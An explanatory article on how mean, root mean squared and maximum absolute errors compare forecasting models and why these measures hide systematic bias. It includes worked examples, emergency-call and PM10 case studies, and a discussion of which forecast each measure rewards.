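# Mean and Maximum Absolute Error in Comparing Forecasting Models, and What They Show About Systematic Bias

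## Forecast errors, their summaries and the meaning of systematic bias

Forecasting means estimating a quantity before anyone can observe it, such as tomorrow's ambulance calls or next month's sales. Several models can usually forecast the same quantity, so researchers and companies compare them by checking each model's forecasts against the same outcomes. This can produce thousands of errors, too many to examine one by one, so studies reduce them to a few numbers per model. A very common one is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the errors regardless of direction. Some studies also report the maximum absolute error, the size of the largest error.

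Mean absolute error (MAE) and maximum absolute error measure the size of a model's errors, but not whether its forecasts were too high or too low. A model whose forecasts scatter evenly around the true values can therefore have the same MAE as a model whose forecasts are always too low, even though only the second has a systematic bias.

*Daily Emergency Call Volume Forecasting using Univariate and Multivariate TimeGPT* (Fass and Ziou, 2026) is a typical comparison. It tests seven models on daily emergency calls in two regions of Quebec, where the average day brings 273 calls. The models range from SARIMAX, a classical statistical method that extrapolates from a series' own recent and seasonal past, to TimeGPT, a large model pretrained on about 100 billion observations from other series. In forecasts made one day ahead from past call counts alone, SARIMAX had the lowest MAE, 19.3 calls, and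 a largest error of 83.9. TimeGPT and the study's baseline, a plain average of the last seven days, both had an MAE of 25.4, with largest errors of 91.0 and 105.0 respectively. Someone who staffs ambulances would also want to know whether SARIMAX tends to forecast too few calls, which can't be determined from its MAE.

### The error and its sign

A forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast. If the model forecasts 280 calls and 290 come in, the error is +10. A positive error means the forecast was too low.

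Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, also subtract the forecast from the actual value, but many forecasters prefer the reverse. The textbook chapter *Error measures* subtracts the actual demand from the forecast because it feels natural for a forecast that is too high to have a positive error. It also advises people to check that they are using the same definition before they discuss errors. Confusing the two conventions reverses the apparent direction of bias but doesn't change the absolute errors, so a study that reports only absolute errors doesn't need to specify which convention it uses.

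All this assumes that the forecast is a single number, called a point forecast. A model can instead forecast a probability, such as a 10% chance of more than 320 calls, or a whole distribution of possible call counts. Such forecasts need different scores, which compare the distribution with the outcome. A point forecast gives only one feature of that distribution, such as its mean or median, and the choice of feature considerably affects what counts as bias.

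### Testing on outcomes the model has not seen

A model's errors on the past data used to fit it don't measure how well it forecasts, because fitting adjusts the model's settings to make those errors small. With enough adjustable settings, a model can reproduce the past almost perfectly, including random variation that won't repeat.

Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, retells the economist Milton Friedman's account of a statistical model he built in 1945 to predict how long turbine-blade alloys survive at high temperatures. The model fitted the existing data very well, and Friedman used it to recommend two new alloys, with predicted lifetimes of several hundred hours. In the laboratory, each ruptured in less than four hours. The broader evidence Armstrong collects also suggests that a good fit to past data is only a weak guide to forecast accuracy, and a weaker one further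 ahead. In a 1990 study, Pant and Starbuck ranked 13 forecasting methods on 1,001 series, once by how well they fitted the past and once by how well they forecast. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49 for forecasts one period ahead and 0.2 for six periods ahead, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

The usual remedy is to split the data by date. Fass and Ziou fitted their models on data from 2012 to 2015, used a 2016 validation set to choose between settings, and scored the final forecasts on a 2017 test set. They also set holidays aside because call volumes behave differently on those days.

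A test set gives a fair measure of forecast error only if nobody uses it to choose models or settings. In a companion study on the same data, *Means vs. Foundation Models for Emergency Call Forecasting*, Fass, Ziou and Auclair-Fortier (2026) compared TimeGPT with two families of generalised averages of recent days. They chose TimeGPT's settings on 2016 data. For the averages, they tried well over a thousand combinations of settings directly on the 2017 test data and reported the best. For forecasts one day ahead, the averages had an MAE of 25.07 and TimeGPT had 25.38. This difference of about 1% is little evidence that the averages forecast better, because their settings were selected from so many tries on the test data itself.

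Leaks can also be less visible. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that smoothing or rescaling a whole series before splitting it lets information about the future slip into the training data. (Not everyone thinks that holding data back is the best protection when the aim is to choose between models: *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* argues that simpler and more convincing methods use the full sample.)

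### Rolling-origin testing

The forecast origin is the date from which a model forecasts, and the horizon is how far ahead it forecasts. The simplest test uses one origin. For example, a forecaster might fit the model to data up to the end of December, forecast January to June, and compare the forecasts with the actual values. For a single series, this gives only one error at each horizon, and the result depends heavily on what happened in those six months.

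In a rolling-origin test, the analyst forecasts from one date, the origin, then moves the origin forward, gives the model the new data and forecasts again. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) uses this method on monthly data from M4, a large forecasting competition that set aside the last 18 months of each series and had entrants forecast all of them from one origin. The study instead forecasts one to six months ahead and moves the origin forward a month at a time until the forecasts reach the end of the 18 months. That gives 13 origins and, with six horizons each, 78 forecasts per series.

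*Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón, 2026) shows how much this can change the result. It compares models that forecast PM10, a class of airborne particles, in the Spanish city of Elche with persistence, the forecast that every coming day will be like the latest one. On a single split, with 2023 as the test year, the machine-learning method XGBoost had errors 23% to 30% smaller than persistence at every horizon from one to seven days. When the origin was rolled month by month from 2020 to 2023, XGBoost was on average about 19% worse than persistence one day ahead, and clearly better only from the fifth day on. SARIMA, which is SARIMAX without outside variables, beat both persistence and XGBoost at all seven horizons.

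The title is a bit broader than the results support, since the single-split test covered only XGBoost and persistence, and that comparison reversed only at short horizons. The two tests also covered different years, so it's hard to say how much of the change came from the rolling procedure and how much from 2023 being an easy year for XGBoost. Either explanation is a reason not to rely on data from one period.

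Rolling-origin tests vary in ways that affect the errors. The training data can grow with each step, or they can keep a fixed length and drop the oldest observations. The analyst can refit the model at every origin or only feed it the new data. Tashman, whose paper from 2000 is the standard reference on such tests, complained that researchers had not formally analysed these choices, which made accuracy studies hard to replicate. The length of the test also matters. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, uses one complete year so that swings within the year don't distort the results. The models also have to face the same task. The evaluation protocol in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) requires identical origins for all methods and compares them only on outcomes that they share, since a model could otherwise look good by skipping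 days that are hard to forecast.

The errors from a rolling origin provide less evidence than the same number of independent errors would. The 78 forecasts in the M4 example cover only 18 outcomes, so one highly unusual month in the middle of the test distorts six of the errors. Armstrong therefore warns that the errors are not independent and that significance tests on them have little value.

### Four summary measures

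Write e₁, e₂, …, eₙ for the n errors of one model on the test set. Four measures cover most of what published comparisons report about them:

- Mean error: ME = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n
- Mean absolute error: MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n
- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]
- Maximum absolute error: the largest of |e₁|, |e₂|, …, |eₙ|

The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so |−3| is 3. All four measures are in the units of the data, such as calls per day. Only the mean error keeps the signs of the errors, and it is the simplest measure of bias. The RMSE squares each error before averaging, so large errors count more than in the MAE.

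Software packages describe the maximum absolute error in confusing ways. IBM calls it MAXAE and describes it as the worst-case scenario, although it is only the worst case among the outcomes in the test. SAS's *Descriptions of Model Selection Criteria* lists a "maximum error", defined as the largest prediction error, and the formula for its percentage version doesn't use absolute values. If the errors are 2 and −9, the largest signed error is 2, while the maximum absolute error is 9.

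Three invented models make the measures concrete. They forecast the same ten periods, with these errors:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Model B | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 12 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| Model C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 | −3 | −5 | −3 | −5 |

Take Model B. Its positive errors add up to 15 and its negative errors to −15, so the mean error is 0. Without the signs the errors add up to 30, which gives an MAE of 3. The squares add up to 184, and the square root of 18.4 is 4.29. The largest miss is the 12 in period 6. The same arithmetic for all three models gives:

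| Model | Mean error | MAE | RMSE | Maximum absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4.07 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 4.29 | 12 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4.07 | 5 |

### Random error and systematic bias

Some error is unavoidable. A bus crash, for example, raises the number of emergency calls, and no model could have predicted it. Errors of this sort occur in both directions and tend to cancel out over many forecasts. Systematic bias is a predictable tendency of the errors to fall on one side, either overall or under identifiable conditions. Because the direction of these errors is predictable, a forecaster could have corrected the forecast beforehand.

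A single error can't show whether the cause was a bad method or chance. Even over a long run, a good model's errors will rarely average exactly zero, so a statistical test is needed to judge whether a mean error is too large to attribute to chance.

Model A has the simplest kind of bias, a constant offset. Every forecast is too low by between 3 and 5, so adding 4 to each would leave errors no larger than 1.

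Model C's forecasts are too low for five periods and then too high for five, so the errors cancel and the mean error is 0. A shop that ordered stock on these forecasts would have run short in the first half and had goods left over in the second. If the switch comes from something recognisable, such as a change of season, the model has a conditional bias, which appears only in some circumstances and can vanish from the overall average.

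This could easily happen with the Quebec data. Fass and Ziou count an average of 291 calls on holidays and 272 on other days. Suppose a model forecast the overall average every day. Its forecasts would be too low by about 18 calls on average on the 76 holidays and too high by less than one on the other 2,025 days, so the mean error would be zero.

Even a forecast that a textbook calls unbiased can have a conditional bias. *Error measures* gives a flat forecast of 11, when demand alternates between 10 and 12, as an example of an unbiased but imprecise forecast. Its mean error is zero, but anyone who noticed the alternation would know the direction of the next miss, so by the definition above the forecast is conditionally biased in every period.

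Model B's mean error is 0, but its median error, the middle value when the errors are sorted, is −2. The model forecast too high in seven of the ten periods, and a large miss in the other direction in period 6 offset those errors. Without period 6, the mean error would be −1.33. A forecast has no mean bias if its errors average zero in the long run, and no median bias if it is too high as often as it is too low. When outcomes are lopsided, with many ordinary days and a few huge ones, a single number generally can't meet both conditions. Whether Model B counts as biased depends on which condition its forecasts are meant to meet.

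## What the mean and the maximum absolute error each measure

Model B has the lowest MAE of the three invented models, at 3 against 4 for A and C. It also has the highest maximum absolute error, at 12 against 5, and a slightly higher RMSE, at 4.29 against 4.07. Both result from its error of 12 in period 6. B's other nine errors are all 3 or smaller, while A's range from 3 to 5, so B is usually closer to the outcome but was much further away once. Whether B is the better model depends on how much harm a single error of 12 would do.

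Models A and C have the same absolute error in each of the ten periods, so any summary of absolute errors is the same for both. Their RMSE is also the same, because squaring removes the sign too. But A's forecasts were always too low, while C's errors changed sign halfway through. A reader could not tell the models apart even from the complete list of absolute errors in order.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, construct a larger example of the conflict between A and B. One model misses by 2 in all 100 cases, while the other misses by 0.5 in 95 cases and by 30 in the remaining five. The second model has a slightly lower MAE (1.975 against 2.000) but a higher RMSE (6.726 against 2.000) and a higher largest absolute error (30 against 2). Changing the sign of any of these errors would not change any of these six numbers.

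In the Quebec comparison of emergency-call forecasts, TimeGPT and the seven-day average tied on MAE, which averages the errors across the whole test set. Their largest errors differed by 14 calls, but each of those errors comes from a single day.

### How the measures limit one another

For any set of n errors, the four measures always fall in the same order:

|mean error| ≤ MAE ≤ RMSE ≤ maximum absolute error ≤ n × MAE

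Let P be the sum of the positive errors and N the sum of the negative ones with their minus signs removed. The mean error is (P − N)/n and the MAE is (P + N)/n, so the MAE exceeds the size of the mean error by 2 min(P, N)/n. The two are equal only if P or N is zero, meaning no two errors have opposite signs. Model A meets this condition, and both measures are 4. In Model B, P and N are equal, so they cancel in the mean error but not in the MAE.

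When a study reports both the mean error and the MAE, readers can also calculate the average shortfall and the average excess per period. The average shortfall, P/n, is (MAE + mean error)/2, and the average excess, N/n, is (MAE − mean error)/2.

The second step follows from an identity in *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* (2017), a conference abstract about ocean forecasts. The squared RMSE equals the squared MAE plus the variance of the absolute errors. For Model B, this gives 18.4 = 9 + 9.4. A variance can't be negative, so the RMSE is never below the MAE, and the two are equal only when every error has the same size.

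The last two steps are simpler. No squared error exceeds the square of the largest absolute error, so the average of the squares can't either. And n × MAE is the sum of all the absolute errors, including the largest, so the maximum can't exceed it. The two are equal only if every other error is zero.

These inequalities are a quick check on published tables. Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, simulated five small sets of four errors each. Two of the five MAEs are above 1.1 (1.16 and 1.33), but only one of the five RMSEs is (1.48). That can't happen if both rows came from the same five sets, so either the table contains a mistake or the sets differed. Their results for larger sets don't have this problem.

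A maximum close to the MAE shows that the errors are of similar size. A constant offset produces this pattern, as in Model A, where the maximum is 1.25 times the MAE. But Model C has the same ratio with a mean error of zero, so the pattern doesn't establish bias. A maximum far above the MAE doesn't rule bias out. If a model's forecasts are too low by 1 in nine periods and by 12 in the tenth, its maximum is almost six times its MAE of 2.1, yet every forecast is too low.

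### Why longer tests have larger maxima

Adding outcomes to a test can raise or lower the MAE, but it can never lower the maximum absolute error. More forecasts mean more chances of a large miss, so the maximum tends to grow even if the model is no worse.

The growth of the maximum absolute error is easy to calculate when errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The probability that one absolute error is at most m is 2Φ(m/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probability that all n absolute errors are at most m is (2Φ(m/σ) − 1)ⁿ. Setting this to one half and solving for m gives the median maximum, which half of all such tests would exceed. The expected MAE is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, however long the test is.

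| Number of errors | Median maximum, normal errors | Multiple of expected MAE, normal errors | Multiple of expected MAE, Laplace errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.83σ | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.70σ | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.39σ | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.98σ | 5.0 | 9.6 |

(The last column is for a distribution with heavier tails, which the next part explains.)

Maxima from tests of different lengths are therefore not comparable. Suppose one model has σ = 10 and is tested on 10,000 outcomes, while another has σ = 14 and is tested on 100. The first will typically have a maximum of about 40 and the second about 38, although the second model's errors are 40% larger on average.

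The maximum also stabilizes much more slowly than the MAE as a test gets longer, so it still varies considerably between long tests. In Chai and Draxler's simulation with σ = 1, the MAEs of the five sets ranged from 0.78 to 0.82 with 100 errors each, and all five were 0.80 with 100,000. With 10,000 normal errors, the middle half of MAEs falls within a band about 0.008σ wide, while the middle half of maxima falls within a band about 0.37σ wide.

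A large maximum may therefore be quite ordinary. For 365 independent normal errors, about nine tests in ten would have a maximum between 3.3 and 4.8 times the expected MAE. In the Quebec study the ratios were 4.3 for SARIMAX, 3.6 for TimeGPT and 4.1 for the seven-day average. None of these suggests that a model failed in some unusual way on its worst day. (Neighbouring days' errors are often related, which makes the calculation only a rough guide.)

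### Heavy tails and faulty data

Many real errors have heavier tails than the normal distribution, so very large errors are more common than they would be if the errors were normal. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that shrink more slowly, is a convenient example. As the table shows, the maximum in a test with 10,000 errors is typically almost ten times the MAE for Laplace errors and five times for normal errors.

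The ratio of RMSE to MAE, which uses all the errors, roughly indicates how heavy the tails of the error distribution are. For unbiased normal errors it is about 1.25. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports an MAE of 0.3308 and an RMSE of 0.5085 for a model of California house prices, a ratio of 1.54. For household electricity use the ratio was 1.86, and in one part of the data a few sharp spikes in demand raised the RMSE especially sharply. Chai and Draxler cite ratios between 1.63 and 2.29 from a 2009 paper by Chai and other colleagues, which compared a model's predictions of nitrogen dioxide with satellite observations. The ratio can also be high when a model forecasts both calm and turbulent periods, if the errors are roughly normal within each period but much larger in the turbulent ones.

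A single faulty observation affects the maximum much more than the mean. Suppose a model forecasts 280 emergency calls, 290 come in, and a clerk drops a digit and records 29. The error changes from 10 to −251. In a year of daily forecasts with an MAE of 19.3, this raises the MAE by about 0.7, or 3%. If the other errors are roughly normal, it raises the RMSE by about 14%. The maximum becomes 251, about three times SARIMAX's actual maximum, and no longer measures the model's performance, so it's worth checking the date and data behind any maximum before using it to compare models.

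### How weakly bias shows in either measure

Suppose now that the normal errors have a bias: their mean is μ instead of zero. The expected MAE becomes

E|e| = σ√(2/π) · exp(−μ²/2σ²) + μ[1 − 2Φ(−μ/σ)]

Statisticians call the distribution of these absolute errors the folded normal, because taking absolute values folds the negative part of the bell curve onto the positive part. When μ is zero, the formula reduces to σ√(2/π).

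The next table compares how bias affects each measure with how it affects the t statistic of the mean error, for a test with 100 independent errors. The t statistic is the mean error divided by its standard error, which is σ/10 here. By convention, values above about 2 or below about −2 are considered hard to attribute to chance.

| Bias | Rise in expected MAE | Rise in median maximum | t statistic of the mean error |
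|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2σ | 2% | 2% | about 2 |
| 0.5σ | 12% | 10% | about 5 |
| 1.0σ | 46% | 28% | about 10 |

A bias of 0.5σ is obvious from the signed errors but easy to miss in the absolute ones. If a model's forecasts all become a little too low, its positive errors grow and its negative errors shrink by the same amount. These changes mostly cancel, so the average size barely changes until many errors have changed sign. For a small bias μ, the MAE rises by a fraction of about μ²/2σ², so halving the bias cuts the effect to a quarter. The RMSE is no better at revealing the bias, since a bias of 0.5σ raises both the MAE and the RMSE by 12%.

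Even these small rises would be hard to notice. A bias of 0.5σ raises the expected MAE by only 0.10σ, and with 100 errors the MAE varies by chance with a standard error of 0.06σ. We also don't know σ beforehand, and an unbiased model with 12% more scatter has the same expected MAE as a model with that bias. SARIMAX's MAE of 19.3 calls would fit normal errors with no bias and a standard deviation of about 24 calls equally as well as normal errors with a standard deviation of 21.5 calls and forecasts that are 11 calls too low on average.

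If the bias is much larger than the scatter, nearly all the errors have the same sign, and the MAE and RMSE both approach the size of the bias. However, a large random scatter could produce the same values.

Robeson and Willmott (2023), in *Decomposition of the mean absolute error (MAE) into systematic and unsystematic components*, propose dividing the MAE into three parts. The first is bias, weighted by the size of the mean error. The second is proportionality error, a tendency to forecast too low when outcomes are high and too high when they are low, or the reverse. They measure it by fitting a line to a plot of the forecasts against the outcomes. The third is the scatter around that line. They split each absolute error in proportion to the three weights and average each part.

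They apply this to a model that estimates the annual flow of the Upper Colorado River from tree rings, before and after a correction for bias. The MAE hardly changed, from 2.12 to 2.05 billion cubic metres, but the two systematic parts together fell from 38% of the MAE to 22%. Judged by the MAE alone, the correction would seem to have achieved almost nothing.

The decomposition requires the signed errors, so a reader can't apply it to a published MAE. It also doesn't replace the mean error, which Robeson and Willmott recommend reporting as well. In their six-point illustration, the forecasts are too low by 1 on average, but the formula assigns only 0.67 of the MAE to bias. The proportionality part doesn't necessarily reflect an error that the forecaster could have corrected beforehand. Good forecasts normally vary less than the outcomes, because nobody can predict the random part of an outcome,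 so they tend to be too low when the outcome turns out high.

### Which decisions each measure suits

The mean absolute error (MAE) fits decisions in which the cost of an error is proportional to its size and the same in both directions. If each unit of unsold stock and each unit of unmet demand cost the same amount, the MAE multiplied by that amount is the average cost per period. Two errors of 5 then cost as much as one error of 10, and they add the same amount to the MAE.

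The maximum absolute error suits decisions that rely on a safety margin, such as the spare capacity of a reservoir or the reserve on an electricity grid, because errors within the margin do no harm but a single larger one is a disaster. But the largest error in a test is a poor choice for the margin itself. If conditions stay the same and the errors are independent, the largest error of a two-year period is equally likely to fall in either year. A margin equal to the largest error of the test year therefore has a 50% chance of being too small the following year.

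Many margins also matter in only one direction. A grid operator who fears a shortage cares about demand forecasts that are too low, but the maximum absolute error may come from one that was too high. The largest underestimate would be more useful to that operator.

Coleman (2025), in *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, argues that no single measure is ideal, because accuracy depends on what the user of the forecasts loses from an error. The paper concerns figures such as the populations of many areas in one year. Coleman proposes asking decision-makers how acceptable they would find various errors, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and fitting a loss of the form |error|ᵖ × actualᑫ to their answers. When p = 1, this loss is the absolute error if q = 0, and the absolute error as a fraction of the actual value if q = −1.

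Even this flexible formula assigns the same loss to errors of equal size in opposite directions. Coleman makes this assumption for simplicity but gives William Tell as a counterexample, because an arrow an inch below the apple is much worse than one an inch above it. When errors in one direction are worse, the best forecast is deliberately off-centre, and neither the MAE nor the maximum absolute error measures what the user cares about.

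### The dispute over MAE and RMSE

Researchers have argued much more about whether to average absolute or squared errors than about the maximum. Willmott and Matsuura (2005) began the modern dispute in the earth sciences with *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*. They called the root mean squared error (RMSE) an inappropriate measure of average error because it mixes the average size of the errors, how much the sizes vary, and the square root of the number of errors. In their example, several sets of four errors all have an MAE of 2.0, but the RMSE ranges from 2.0, when all four errors are the same size, to 4.0, when one error is 8 and the other three are zero.

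Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura (2017), in *Climate and other models may be more accurate than reported*, point out that the RMSE can rise while the MAE falls, and that the RMSE often grows with the area or period under study because larger samples contain more outliers. They argue that policymakers who rely on the RMSEs in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change probably underestimate how accurate climate models are.

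Chai and Draxler replied that the RMSE is not ambiguous and is the better choice when errors follow a normal distribution. With 100 or more such errors, the RMSE is enough to reconstruct nearly the whole distribution. They also valued its sensitivity to large errors, which often makes differences between models clearer. They did not claim that the RMSE is better in general, and they recommended reporting several measures.

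Chai and Draxler's simulation also weakens the objection about sample size. The RMSE can never exceed √n × MAE, a ceiling that rises with n, but the RMSE of the simulated errors settled at 1.00. As long as the errors have a finite variance, the RMSE approaches a fixed value in a long test, whereas the maximum of normal errors keeps growing. Part of the dispute also came from confusing the mean squared error with its square root. Willmott and colleagues had objected in an earlier paper that measures built on squares break the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Chai and Draxler showed that this is true of the mean squared error but not of the RMSE.

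Chai and Draxler's case for the RMSE assumes that the errors are unbiased. If the bias is severe, they suggest removing it before calculating the RMSE. Readers can therefore treat a published RMSE as the spread of the errors only if someone has checked that the mean error is close to zero.

Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, considers the choice between the two a false dichotomy. The argument starts from likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the observed data. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the likelihood falls as the sum of squared errors rises, so the model with the lowest RMSE has the highest likelihood. If the errors are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, the likelihood falls as the sum of absolute errors rises, so the model with the lowest MAE has the highest likelihood. For other error distributions,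 a third measure may be better than both.

The same reasoning applies to the maximum absolute error. If errors are uniformly distributed between −a and a, the likelihood is (1/(2a))ⁿ, which is highest for the smallest a that covers every error. The most likely model is then the one with the smallest maximum absolute error. Chai and Draxler describe the MAE as suitable for uniformly distributed errors, but by Hodson's argument the maximum would be the natural choice. Few real forecasts have errors with such a hard limit.

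Hodson traces the disagreement back over two centuries and recounts that in 1920 the statistician Ronald Fisher proved that squared errors are optimal under a normal distribution. Fisher let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute errors often work better in practice, because real observations include outliers. The theoretical advantage of squared errors is small. If errors are normal, σ can be estimated by the RMSE or by 1.25 times the MAE, and the second estimate has a standard error only about 7% larger. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* similarly recommends the MAE for real-time use, where bad observations are likely, and says the RMSE might be preferable for large samples that have gone through quality control.

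Hodson's argument about which model the data support is convincing, but it doesn't cover the losses that errors cause. A company whose losses grow with the square of the error should judge forecasts by squared errors even if the errors follow a Laplace distribution. Baygin and colleagues choose the measure by purpose, using the RMSE when large errors are costly and the MAE for the typical error in the units of the data. A fair comparison also requires fitting the competing models in the same way. Hewamalage and colleagues have seen studies that compare models by MAE after training their own model to minimise absolute errors and all its rivals to minimise squared errors.

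### Steadier measures of large errors

One alternative to the maximum for measuring large errors is a high quantile, such as the 95th percentile of the absolute errors, which 5% of them exceed. For unbiased normal errors it is 1.96σ, and a longer test makes the estimate more precise rather than larger. Coleman mentions a 1992 study by Smith and Sincich that compared forecasts by the 90th percentile of their percentage errors.

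A quantile doesn't reflect how large the errors above it are. In Baygin and colleagues' example with five errors of 30 among 100, the 95th percentile falls on the boundary between 0.5 and 30, so it could be either value or something in between, depending on the software's convention. With four errors of 30, the 95th percentile would be 0.5, well below the other model's constant error of 2.

The average of the worst 5% of errors avoids this problem. It is 30 with five large errors and 24.1 with four. For normal errors it is about 2.34σ at any test length. But it is more sensitive to bad data than the 95th percentile. In the earlier example of the missing digit, the worst 5% of a year is about 18 days. The one false error would raise the average error on those days by roughly a fifth but would hardly change the 95th percentile. Both measures need a fairly long test, since 5% of ten errors is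 only half an error.

A third option is the share of errors above a tolerance, which suits users who know what size of error causes trouble. The ranking of the models can depend on the tolerance. In the invented example, Model B ranks better at a tolerance of 4, which 30% of Model A's errors and 10% of B's exceed. Model A ranks better at a tolerance of 10, which none of its errors and 10% of B's exceed. Users should therefore set the tolerance according to the decision they are making, before anyone looks at the errors.

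The share of forecasts within a tolerance is easy to interpret but imprecise in short tests. Baygin and colleagues calculate 95% intervals for a success rate of 95%, and the same arithmetic applies to this share. With 40 cases the interval is 83.5% to 98.6%, and with 4,000 it is 94.3% to 95.6%. These intervals assume independent cases, so they are too narrow for overlapping forecasts from a rolling origin.

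The last alternative takes a maximum over conditions instead of over individual errors. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) tested seven forecasting models on data from air quality, wind power, electricity transformers and road traffic. They corrupted the recent sensor readings that the models used as input, but left the outcomes to be forecast unchanged. The eight types of fault included noise, gradual drift, missing data and a sensor stuck at one value. For each fault, they averaged the squared errors over many forecasts and severities, then took the largest of the eight averages.

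The ranking on clean data often changed under faults. On road traffic, PatchTST, a transformer neural network, had the lowest mean squared error with clean readings, 0.453 against 0.575 for the network ModernTCN. Under each model's worst fault, PatchTST's error was the higher of the two, 0.759 against 0.728. The order under faults was the same in two more training runs of both models from different random starting points.

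Windmann and colleagues also report how many times larger each model's error is under the worst fault than with clean readings. This ratio can mislead by itself, because a model that forecasts badly with clean readings has less accuracy to lose. On the transformer data, a recurrent network had the smallest ratio, 1.06, but also the highest clean error of all seven models. Its error under the worst fault was 0.707, well above the best model's 0.548.

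Taking the maximum over averages usually makes the result steadier. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the ratio varied by no more than 0.118 between the three training runs. But on air quality, PatchTST's ratio was 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35 in the three runs, while its error on clean data barely changed. Adding a ninth fault could only raise the worst result, just as lengthening a test can only raise the ordinary maximum. Windmann and colleagues warn that the faults are simulated and that the scores can't certify a model as safe.

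All these alternatives still discard the sign of the error. For example, a drifting sensor shifts its readings in one direction and may shift the forecasts the same way, but the average squared error under drift doesn't show whether the forecasts became too high or too low. Calculating the quantiles and tolerance shares separately for positive and negative errors would preserve the sign with almost no extra computation.

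## Which forecast each measure rewards

The MAE, the RMSE and the maximum absolute error don't show whether a model's forecasts are too high or too low, but choosing a model by one of them can favour forecasts that consistently err in one direction. Each measure is lowest when the forecast equals a particular feature of the distribution of possible outcomes, called the target. The target is the mean for the RMSE, the median for the MAE, and the midpoint between the lowest and highest outcomes for the maximum absolute error. When the distribution is skewed, these usually differ, and only forecasting the mean gives errors that average zero.

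Picking the model with the lowest MAE favours forecasts close to the median, however the models were fitted. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you’re precise?* (2019) rejects the view, held by some forecasters, that the type of forecast a measure rewards matters only when fitting a model.

### Why the targets differ

Let Y be the uncertain outcome, μ its mean and x the forecast. The error Y − x equals (Y − μ) + (μ − x). Squaring this and taking the expected value gives

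E(Y − x)² = Var(Y) + (μ − x)²

The cross term is zero because Y − μ has mean zero. The forecaster can't change the variance of the outcome, so the expected squared error is smallest when x = μ.

For the absolute error, suppose the forecaster raises x by a tiny amount δ. The error grows by δ if the outcome is at or below x and shrinks by δ if the outcome is above it. The expected absolute error therefore changes by about

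δ × [P(Y ≤ x) − P(Y > x)]

Raising the forecast reduces the expected absolute error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, and increases the error once more than half lies below. The best forecast is therefore the median. Only the probability on each side matters, so making the largest outcomes even larger wouldn't change the best forecast.

When a model forecasts the same value x for every outcome in a fixed set, its maximum absolute error is smallest if x is midway between the lowest outcome, L, and the highest, H. The maximum error is the larger of |x − L| and |H − x|. These two distances add up to at least H − L, so the larger one is at least (H − L)/2, and it equals (H − L)/2 only when x = (L + H)/2.

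The midpoint is an odd target because it depends on the length of the test as well as on the distribution. An exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which produces many small outcomes and a few large ones, has a median of 0.69. The midpoint averages about 1.5 in a test with 10 outcomes, 2.6 with 100 and 3.7 with 1,000. The forecaster also can't know the smallest and largest outcomes beforehand.

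In a symmetric distribution such as the normal, the mean and median are equal, and the midpoint is equally likely to fall above or below them. The choice of measure then doesn't bias the forecast upward or downward.

### An example with skewed demand

Suppose a shop sells a spare part, and demand over ten periods is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 5 and 12. The median is 0, the mean is 2 and the midpoint is 6. Using each of these as a constant forecast gives:

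| Forecast | MAE | RMSE | Maximum absolute error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (median) | 2.0 | 4.17 | 12 | +2 |
| 2 (mean) | 2.6 | 3.66 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 (midpoint) | 5.2 | 5.42 | 6 | −4 |

The forecast with the lowest MAE is too low by 2 on average. A shop that followed it when ordering would never stock the part and would miss all 20 sales. The forecast with the lowest maximum error is too high by 4 on average, which is twice the mean demand.

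Such demand is common for slow-selling goods. *Error measures* gives three examples in which daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6. The median is zero in all three, so a forecast of zero has the lowest expected MAE. The same is true of any Poisson distribution with a mean below about 0.69. Zero would therefore be the best forecast by MAE even for an item that sells an average of two units every three days.

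Adding up forecasts can make the problem worse. If ten shops each had the demand in the table, their MAE-optimal forecasts would add up to zero, although together they could expect to sell 20 parts per period. Means always add up to the mean of the total, but medians generally don't add up to the median of the total. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) shows this with two products whose demand follows the same skewed distribution, with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678. The medians add up to 3.356, but if the two demands are uncorrelated, the median of total demand is 3.672. A company that wants its product forecasts to add up to its total forecast therefore has a reason to judge them by squared error.

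The same targets apply to models whose forecasts vary, such as Model B from the earlier invented example. Its errors range from −3 to 12, with a mean of 0 and a median of −2. Lowering every forecast by 2 would cut the MAE from 3 to 2.4, but the mean error would become +2. Raising every forecast by 4.5 would cut the maximum from 12 to 7.5, but the MAE would double to 6 and the mean error would become −4.5.

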